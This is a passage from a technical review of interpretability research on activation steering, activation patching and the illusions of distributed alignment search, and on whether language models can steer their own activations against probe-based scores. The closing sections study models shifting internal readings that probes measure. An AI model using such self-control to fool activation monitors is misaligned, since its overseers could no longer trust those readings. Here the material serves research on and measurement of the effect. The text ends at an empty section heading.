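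They built a behavior manifold from the model's output probabilities in the same way. They represented each output as a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for everything else. They then averaged these lists by answer, took the square root of each entry, and fitted another curve. Distances between the square-rooted lists are proportional to the Hellinger distance, (1/√2)‖√p − √q‖, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

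For each pair of answers, they then compared the distance along the behavior curve with both the distance along the activation curve and the straight-line distance in activation space.

| Task | Correlation with behavior: along the curve | Correlation with behavior: straight line | Unnaturalness of output: curved path | Unnaturalness of output: straight path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
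| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence that the curves have the same shape than they appear. Distance along a curve is the sum of its steps, so if the steps are roughly equal, the distance between two ages is roughly proportional to the difference between them. This would be true even if each age had a random vector, because random vectors in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Two curves that pass through the ages in the same order would then have highly correlated distances, whatever their shapes. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order, so a correlation of 0.999 mostly shows that both curves have even spacing. Comparing straight-line distances in both spaces would be a fairer test of whether the curves have the same shape.

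The steering experiment is better evidence. For every pair of answers, the researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line, one at a time, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Going from Monday to Thursday along the curve moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbors, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the expected answers.

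For example, if the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the center. It would be between 0.81 and 1.22 from each day, so not close to any of them.

The last two columns of the table measure how unnatural the outputs were. For each path, the researchers averaged the distance from the output p to the nearest distribution q on the behavior curve, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Straight paths scored 2.8 times as high as curved paths on average. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the output should be natural anyway. Between those averages, "natural" means close to a fitted curve, and Gupta and colleagues found almost no natural weekday activations there.

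### From behavior back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the behavior curve and searched for activations that would produce each output on it, without requiring the activations to stay near the activation curve. They searched in the 32 leading dimensions of the space in which they had fitted that curve.

Many activations could produce the same output. For weekdays, the output has only seven free numbers, so about 25 of the 32 dimensions could vary without changing it, at least for small steps. Even so, the activations the search found followed the activation curve fairly well. Their R² with the curve was 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for a straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24). Requiring these outputs therefore makes the activations curve in a similar way, but they may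 still be far from natural ones in directions where the activation curve barely extends, which these figures don't measure.

### Beyond weekdays and ages

The method needs a small set of answers with a known order, and it measures only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues extended it to two dimensions by giving the model long random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed either the row or the column and barely affected the other. They also applied the method to a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. In that network, straight paths produced blurred images of the car, while curved paths moved it smoothly up the hill.

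Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, steered without labeled averages or a known order. They trained a network to map activations close together when they lead to similar outputs, and used that map to choose paths through activation space. On the same four tasks, their paths reliably reached the intended answer. The outputs along the way were more natural than those of earlier methods for the 7 weekdays and 12 months, but less natural for the 22 letters and 91 ages. They say explicitly that they claim only a useful approximation to a smooth manifold, not that a true one exists.

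For behaviors like power-seeking, there is no obvious list of values to draw a curve through. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies nonlinear steering to such traits and finds that it helps most where the activations are most curved. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best local steering direction for a trait varied across regions of activation space, often in clusters. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* takes a more general approach by training a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from noise, on natural activations. After steering, it adds some noise to the activation and has the diffusion model remove it, which should bring the activation back toward the natural distribution while keeping most of the intended change.

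### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame a small part of the steering vector for much of the damage. They start with a loss L(v), the average of −log P(y) over a set of prompts, where v is the steering vector and y is a token that signals the intended behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. For a small step t along a unit direction u,

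L(v + tu) ≈ L(v) + t·(g·u) + ½t²·uᵀHu

where g is the gradient. Azizi and colleagues call the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues (in absolute value) sharp, and those with the smallest flat.

Azizi and colleagues show that H equals α² times the average of the Fisher matrix F at the steered activations, plus a term for the curvature of the later layers. They say this term is usually smaller, so the sharp directions are roughly the ones that are most active on average across prompts.

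They estimated H from 12 prompts for each of 36 conditions (three models, four tasks, and three layers per model and task). They then projected the usual steering vector onto the 15 sharpest directions and rescaled the result to the vector's original length. At each of ten steering strengths, they counted how often the first token was more likely to signal the opposite of the intended behavior.

| Model | Sentiment | Sycophancy | Toxicity | Refusal |
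| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69–77% | 53–96% | 69–100% | 97–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76–88% | 99–100% | 90–97% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 60–75% | 76–88% | 80–89% | 61–72% |

Azizi and colleagues overstate their result when they say that sharp directions reverse behavior in all 36 conditions. Every rate for sharp directions is above 50%, but the count includes inputs where the opposite token was already more likely before steering, and random directions gave rates of 60–86% in most conditions. Only 17 of the 36 sharp rates are above 86%, 10 of them in Llama. The second derivative can't explain a reversal either, because uᵀHu is the same for u and −u, and whether a small step helps or hurts depends on the gradient.

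Their correction, which removes the sharp part of the steering vector, is more persuasive. The sharp part holds only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so removing it changes the vector's length and direction only slightly. But the corrected vector scored better in all 25 tests on generated text. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 out of 1. In Llama, the correction reduced the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions by a factor of three to four.

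This is hard to reconcile with the idea that validity depends only on distance. The original and cleaned vectors move an activation to points separated by at most 22% of the length of the steering step, so their distances from the natural activations can't differ by more than that. But the strength of the later layers' response differs a lot. The sharp directions also had almost no overlap with the directions in which natural activations vary most, though Azizi and colleagues compared them in only one condition.

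Weaker steering might explain some of the improvement, though. Removing the most sensitive directions weakens the whole intervention, and the experiments used one fixed strength per task. Ruling this out would require comparing the cleaned vector with the original vector at the original's best strength.

### Are concept directions sharp?

*Playing Devil's Advocate* and many similar studies steer along concept directions, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* found that models are unusually sensitive to changes along these directions. For example, rotating an activation toward "wealth" or "gender" changed the later layers more than rotating it toward a random direction, at every angle and for at least 63% of starting points. But this sensitivity doesn't always make the output incoherent, since steering along a mixture of the two concept directions still produced sensible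 text that was both poverty-themed and feminine-coded.

The two studies measure different things. The steering Hessian describes the effect of tiny steps on one target token. The rotation experiments used steps large enough to leave an activation plateau and counted any change in the late-layer activations. A Hessian also can't capture the exponents above 2 found in those experiments, because they appear only at larger steps.

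Their results are compatible. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have about 0.4% of its squared length in any 15 directions, so a steering vector with 1–5% in the 15 sharp directions is roughly 3 to 14 times as concentrated there. But at least 95% of its squared length still lies elsewhere, so a concept direction can be more sensitive than a random one and still be far from the most sensitive directions. Measuring plateau-breaking angles along the sharp directions would show whether the model is most sensitive to the same directions for tiny steps as for large ones.

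## What can activation patching show about the directions a model uses?

A successful patch shows that a direction can change a model's behavior, but not that the model uses that direction to produce the behavior when nobody intervenes. Patching along a single learned direction can change the output even where replacing the entire activation has almost no effect, and the way researchers search for directions makes this common.

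### Whole activations, subspaces and learned subspaces

Patching needs two texts. The base text is the one the model processes during the experiment, and the source text supplies the replacement. Let h_b and h_s be their activations at the same layer and position, and let Δ = h_s − h_b. Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation:

h_b ← h_b + Δ = h_s

Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the patch is

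h_b ← h_b + PPᵀΔ

For a single direction v, this becomes h_b ← h_b + (v·Δ)v. The reading along v changes to its value in the source text, and the readings along all perpendicular directions stay the same.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to patch. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows, such as "work out which name appears twice, then give the other one". The algorithm determines what the answer should be if one of its variables took its value from the source text and everything else stayed the same. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace to make these answers likely. As Grant and colleagues write it, the patched activation is

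ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh_b + DWh_s]

where W is a learned invertible matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects which coordinates to swap. If W is a rotation, this is the same as subspace patching, and the selected rows of W are the columns of P. The training loss over N pairs of texts is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(cₖ | xₖ, ĥₖ)

where xₖ is the kth base text, ĥₖ is its patched activation and cₖ is the answer the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide the theory behind such tests, which treats an understandable algorithm as a faithful simplification of the network's detailed workings. But the loss rewards any patch that produces the right answer, whether or not the model normally produces it that way.

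### A three-neuron example

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the problem in a network with three hidden neurons. The network turns an input number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 also varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

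Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so Δ = (4, 0, 4).

| What is patched | Hidden activation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching neuron 3, although it leaves neuron 3 unchanged. The two inputs differ along this direction because they differ in neuron 1. The patch adds this difference along the whole direction, which also changes neuron 2, giving it a value that no input produces. If the direction made an angle α with neuron 1, neuron 2 would change by 4 cos α sin α. This is largest at 45°, so a search for the strongest such patch would mix the disconnected and dormant directions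 equally.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this example. If we rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of the neurons, that neuron receives the input and passes it to the output, while one of the other two is disconnected and the other is dormant. So in this small linear network, which direction counts as the real one depends on treating individual neurons as meaningful units. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward part and the residual stream.

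### Names in GPT-2

A test for the same effect in a language model used GPT-2 and short texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal about which position holds the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but the earlier work found no significant contribution from it.

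Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the activations of this part's 3,072 hidden neurons that seems to carry the position signal. The neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 rows, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the matrix's output. They split the learned direction into a component that has no effect on this output and a component that does, then patched along each separately. For comparison, they learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

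Each patch's effect was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, which is the difference between the two names' scores. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name, and above 100% it favors the wrong one.

| What is patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the other name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hidden neurons of the feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
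| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Only the part it reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping every hidden neuron slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, but swapping along one direction nearly halved it. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the three-neuron example. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so the direction isn't specific to the training sentences. A 100-dimensional subspace behaved similarly, with its effect falling from 62% to 17% when the researchers separated the ignored and read parts of each direction.

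They also gave the feed-forward layer random weights and trained a direction on its activations. To keep the model working, they left the real layer's output in place and added only the change that the patch made to the random layer's output. This direction reduced the preference more than the original one did. So DAS can find a direction that appears to carry the position signal even in a component that has learned nothing, as long as the component receives the signal and writes to the residual stream before later layers read it.

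Makelov and colleagues expect many such directions in feed-forward layers between two components that exchange information. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching all the hidden neurons did almost nothing. They prove that each of these patches is equivalent to a small edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

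### Is the effect an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary along some directions that the next weights ignore, so a genuine representation can also include such directions. They would treat a well-supported case of such an effect as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the network.

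The test can reject genuine representations, such as neuron 3 of the small network. The neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the neuron that carries the signal.

This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do with such vectors, removes the loss, because the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling makes the loss even larger. The test doesn't help in this network with or without rescaling, because the output reads only one direction, so the readable parts of different patches differ only in length. Neuron 3 and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both keep their full effect with rescaling, and keep 20% and 40% of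 it without. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix reads 768 directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% interchange accuracy a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They think the score-based measure exaggerates the effect, because it would count a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%. The arithmetic is right, but the model's preference in these sentences is much stronger, about 33 to 1 on average. Reducing the score by 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large change even though the top answer stays the same. Several heads carry the position signal, so changing any one of them would not necessarily change the answer.

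Their criticism of Makelov and colleagues' facts experiment is more convincing. The experiment used a separate direction for each pair of facts, trained and tested on that same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts in general.

The two sides agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and got about 4% accuracy in the feed-forward part and 70% in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the paper that introduced DAS and a co-author of the reply, is also a co-author of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

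The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the patch is evidence for. It shows a real fact about GPT-2, that pushing an activation along the learned direction changes the answer. But it is weak evidence that GPT-2 sends the position signal through this feed-forward part, because swapping all the hidden neurons transfers everything the part computes from the source text and barely changes the answer. The part could contain two signals that cancel, like the directions with effects of +4 and −4 in the small network, but Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports their view. Even if the signals exist, their combined contribution to the answer is close to zero in a normal run.

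### Patched activations that no text would produce

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works by giving neuron 2 a value it never has naturally. Grant and colleagues show that patching often moves activations outside their natural range. Swapping coordinates between two points in a disc can produce a point √2 times as far from the center as the edge, as in the toy model with activations on a circle. But if both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it.

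Patching one coordinate at a time can move a point out of a connected set of any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The proof assumes that patching never leaves the set. We can then choose any value that each coordinate takes somewhere in the set and patch these values in one by one, and the final point will still be in the set. The set therefore contains every combination of its coordinates' values, so if it is connected, it must be a box. The proof doesn't establish how many points leave other shapes or how far they go.

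Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. They compared modified and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. All three methods produced activations that were farther from natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues say this doesn't make the methods invalid.

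Whether the departure matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Patching neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but its only abnormality is a mismatch with neuron 1, which doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioral null space, because it doesn't change the output. The point (3, 2, 1) also differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only by a vector in this null space. That makes the departure harmless to a claim about the final output, but not to a claim about which neurons carry the signal.

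They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example has three units that read a four-coordinate activation h:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

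| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B + δ: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B + δ: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding δ makes the network classify both B activations as A. The first change depends entirely on unit 3, which is 0 for every natural activation. If we move either modified activation to the nearest point between the two A activations, we get (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0 and the network no longer chooses A. Someone who checked only the network's answers after adding δ would see neither problem and would think the experiment had completely succeeded.

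### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

Steering along a fitted curve is one way to stay near natural activations. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty to DAS, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should give the first variable the value u and leave the second at w. They average natural activations from texts where the variables already have these values, and use the average h* as a target for the patched activation ĥ:

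L* = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. The full training loss is the usual DAS loss plus a multiple of L*. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small multiple brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

In a second version, the penalty covers only the learned subspaces and replaces the usual loss. The researchers tested it on a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes, using two informative dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance in the informative dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. When they trained subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another, the new loss gave higher accuracy than the usual one. Across these runs, subspaces that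 had moved activations farther from natural ones during training tended to do worse on the new classes (R² = 0.73).

The penalty requires natural examples of every combination of values, which may be hard to find for variables less clearly defined than class labels. The improvement on new classes comes only from artificial data. Grant and colleagues point out that a shorter distance from natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

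### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Researchers have often reported learned subspaces that change the output more than the whole activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. They measure the output by the log-odds of the source text's answer over the base text's answer. Let w be the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activation, taken halfway between h_b and h_s. Patching along a direction d adds the vector (d·Δ)d, so to first order it changes the log-odds by

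e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Summing e(d) over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the first-order effect of whole-state patching. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the whole-state effect only if the other directions' effects add up to a negative number. In the three-neuron network, where the first-order formula is exact, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole-state effect of 4.

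For one pair of texts, the largest effect of patching a single direction is ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), which occurs along the direction halfway between w and Δ. In the three-neuron network, this is about 8.3, so a patch from the input 5 can raise the output from 1 to 9.3. Patching the rest of the activation would then lower it by 4.3. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole activation. At the last activation before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

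The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows, until the model is almost certain of the new answer, so training favors directions near this maximum. The tests covered 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included grammar, sentiment and facts about cities. At the last activation, whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input text. DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

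Changing only the loss removed most of the excess. With a squared-error loss whose target was the effect of replacing the input, DAS typically came within 3% of that effect. With a loss that compares the patched model's whole output distribution with the distribution for the source text, the median effects were 0.91 to 1.06 times the effect of replacing the input.

Perhaps the rest of the activation has an opposing effect because the texts differ in a second way that works against the first. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. DAS still had a larger effect than replacing the input in all 84 combinations of model and task.

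They also patched activations inside six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched a second part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

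Much of the excess comes from attention. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a short movie review, and the researchers patched the activation of the verb "cherished" at layer 10. Whole-state patching had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, and DAS had 86%. When they kept all later attention patterns fixed at their original values, the effect of DAS fell to 9%. The learned direction worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb, which the natural activation from the source text does not do. Across all the places tested, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess.

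Training with squared error reduced the excess inside the models only when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. The learned patch's effect then came close to that target. When the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, the median excess was 9% of that effect, close to the 11% for the usual loss. This shows that the loss largely determines how strong a learned patch is. It doesn't show that the model uses the weaker direction, because many directions can have the same effect.

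A patching method may therefore rank higher than others without finding the right direction more accurately. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, and no other method consistently beats it, but its training objective alone could produce this lead.

Whole-state patching is also an imperfect reference. In Pythia-410m, patching the activations at two words of a review in one layer changed the output about 1.2 times as much as replacing the whole input. This happened because the patched run combined activations from two different texts, which made the combination unnatural even though each replacement activation was natural by itself.

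### What a successful patch establishes

If a patch along d changes the output, then d is active, at least for a step of that size, and the two texts' activations differ along d. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 meets both conditions, but the network sends its input through neuron 3. So a direction can vary across natural activations and affect the output without carrying information from the input to the output.

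The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has better support. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the main name-copying heads can't read, its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads known to write the position signal wrote different amounts along it for the two orders of names. This evidence connects the direction to the computation GPT-2 performs without intervention. Patching the direction also had more effect than patching the whole residual stream, so such an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The excess is best attributed to the training objective.

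Successful patches are also a poor way to count the directions a model uses. In the three-neuron network, natural activations lie on one line and the output depends on one direction. But patching along neuron 3, (1, 1, 0), the line itself, the output weights, or any of infinitely many directions in between gives exactly the same result.

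## Can a model choose where its activations go?

In steering and patching, a researcher edits activations from outside, but a model can also shift its own activations along some directions, called controllable directions. Models easily increase their activation along a concept's direction when a prompt names the concept. They can barely do so when the only information they get about a direction is a numerical score. Nobody has yet measured how many dimensions the controllable directions span.

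### Monkeys and a cursor

The question comes from neuroscience, where experimenters can reward an animal for producing a chosen pattern of brain activity. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained two rhesus macaques to move a cursor to on-screen targets using only motor cortex activity. Between 85 and 91 electrodes recorded how often nearby neurons fired, and a formula turned these counts into the cursor's velocity.

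The counts don't vary independently, partly because neurons share inputs. Each day, the researchers fitted a 10-dimensional flat space to the main patterns of joint variation and called it the intrinsic manifold. Like other linear measures, this fit could overstate the activity's intrinsic dimension.

During each session, the researchers changed the formula that moved the cursor. Suppose there are only three neurons, and the third always fires at the average rate of the other two. If the new formula moves the cursor according to the difference between the first two, the monkey can succeed with patterns it already produces. If the formula instead uses the difference between the third neuron and the average of the other two, every familiar pattern gives zero, so the monkey has to make the third neuron fire at a different rate from that average.

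Both kinds of change made the monkeys worse at first. Within a few hundred trials, they regained good control when the new formula stayed inside the intrinsic manifold, but mostly remained impaired when it did not. The difference was clear in both animals (p < 10⁻⁶ and p < 10⁻³) over 42 inside-manifold sessions and 54 outside-manifold sessions. When the original formula returned, performance dipped briefly after the inside-manifold sessions but not after the outside-manifold ones. We would expect this dip if the monkeys had learned a new skill and had to unlearn it.

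Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of formula for initial difficulty and for their angle to the original formula, so neither factor explains the result. But each session lasted only hours, and they suggest that several days of practice might help with formulas outside the manifold.

The monkeys may have succeeded by reusing movement plans. If planning to reach left now moves the cursor up, a monkey can plan to reach left whenever the target is above. A language model that writes freely has a similar option, because it can change its activations by choosing different words.

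### Neurofeedback in a prompt

Ji-An and colleagues adapted this kind of experiment to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used short first-person sentences describing moral or immoral behavior. For each sentence, they averaged a layer's activations over the tokens and measured the result along a target axis. They labeled the sentence 1 if this value was above the median and 0 otherwise. They then prompted the model with up to 256 labeled sentences. The prompt described the label as a score of the model's "brain" activation but didn't identify the axis.

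One target axis was the direction of a linear probe trained with logistic regression to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the same layer's activations, numbered from highest to lowest variance. Most of these components had little or no overlap with the moral axis.

In the reporting task, the models had to predict the label of a new sentence. Accuracy improved with more examples and was highest for the moral axis. It was also higher for early components than for late ones, so both an axis's meaning and its variance seem to matter. A linear classifier with direct access to the activations was much more accurate than the models.

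In the control tasks, the researchers told the model to imitate label 0 or label 1. Under "explicit control", the model wrote its own sentence. Under "implicit control", the researchers supplied a sentence from the dataset, chosen without regard to the label, and measured whether the activations on that sentence still shifted.

Explicit control worked best along the moral axis, and better along early components than late ones. It was usually stronger in deeper layers and larger models. Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its readings on the moral axis beyond the range seen without the task. Implicit control followed a similar pattern but was much weaker, so most of the effect depended on the words the model wrote.

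### Did they measure a dimension?

Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models have a "metacognitively controllable space" with between 32 and 128 dimensions, or about 1% to 3% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. They base this estimate on what they call control precision, which is a prompt's effect on its target component divided by the average size of its effects on all components. On average, this ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512.

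This ratio measures how selectively a model can control its activations, not how many independent directions it can control. Suppose a model can shift its activations along only one direction, toward more moral or less moral text. Then every prompt causes the same shift, apart from its sign, whichever component the prompt targets.

| Target component | Size of the effect on it (standard deviations) | Control precision |
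| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The precision falls below 1 between components 32 and 128, as it did in the experiment, even though the controllable space has only one dimension. Ji-An and colleagues also found that prompts targeting an early component usually moved it less than prompts targeting other axes did, which suggests widely shared shifts.

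The choice of components also limits the estimate. The researchers tested no components between 32 and 128, so the range reflects that gap. They fitted the components to 600 sentences, which can differ in at most 599 directions, so component 512 is close to the last direction in which the sample varies. A more varied collection of texts would give different components.

Weak control along component 512 could also mean that the model failed to work out what the labels meant, in which case its score doesn't show whether it could move along that axis. Late components were harder to report as well as to control, which suggests that this was a problem. The experiment does establish that models tend to control meaningful and high-variance axes more easily, at least when the examples come from a single subject.

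### Control without a choice of words

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) objects that a model could succeed at explicit control by imitating text. If the sentences labeled 1 are about helping people, the model can write another one, and its activations will change to match. Anyone who reads the prompt could do the same without access to the activations. Implicit control has a similar problem. The model may have planned a sentence about helping people before the researchers filled in a different one, and its activations could still reflect that plan.

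Their stricter test removes the examples. The model has to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and receives a score from 0 to 100 after each. The instructions tell it to maximize the score but not what the score measures. In the first condition, the score is a probe's estimated probability that the sentence is, for example, positive in tone. In the second, it is 100 minus that number, and in the third, it is random. If the model controls its activations, the probe's output should end up higher in the first condition than in the second.

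The researchers ran this on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at five depths in each. They used about 250 sentences from each of three datasets. They tested both the probe's output and the model's own answer to questions such as whether the sentence was positive or negative.

| Dataset | Significant effects on the probe's output | Significant effects on the model's answers |
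| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Moral acceptability | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| True and false statements | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Of 120 tests, 45 were significant, far more than chance would produce. But every effect was smaller than 0.5 standard deviations or the equivalent measure for proportions. For bell-shaped data, a gap of 0.5 means that a random session from the first condition has a higher reading than one from the second only 64% of the time. When the models were told that a probe computed the score from their activations, 38 tests were significant, so the information didn't help.

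The effects were also inconsistent in direction. In at least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe's output, the one-sided p-value was above 0.99, meaning activations moved the wrong way by more than chance would explain. The scores therefore seem to affect activations in ways that have little to do with maximizing the scores.

Some of the successes may have the same cause. If the probe gives a sentence a score of 70, the prompt shows 70 in the first condition and 30 in the second. A conversation full of high scores may read as more positive than one full of low scores, which would raise the sentiment probe's output even if the model had no control over its activations. This might be why sentiment produced the most significant results.

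The experiment undermines the argument that Ji-An and colleagues' results show access to internal states, but it doesn't show that their models relied on imitation. Aoki and colleagues say that failure on their test doesn't rule out control. A model might be able to move along an axis but not identify it from 50 numbers. The test also doesn't show what larger or newer models can do, whether naming the target would help, or whether training could create an ability that prompts don't bring out. Training changes a model's weights, so it may be the closest equivalent to giving the monkeys more days of practice.

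### Separating the writer from the activations

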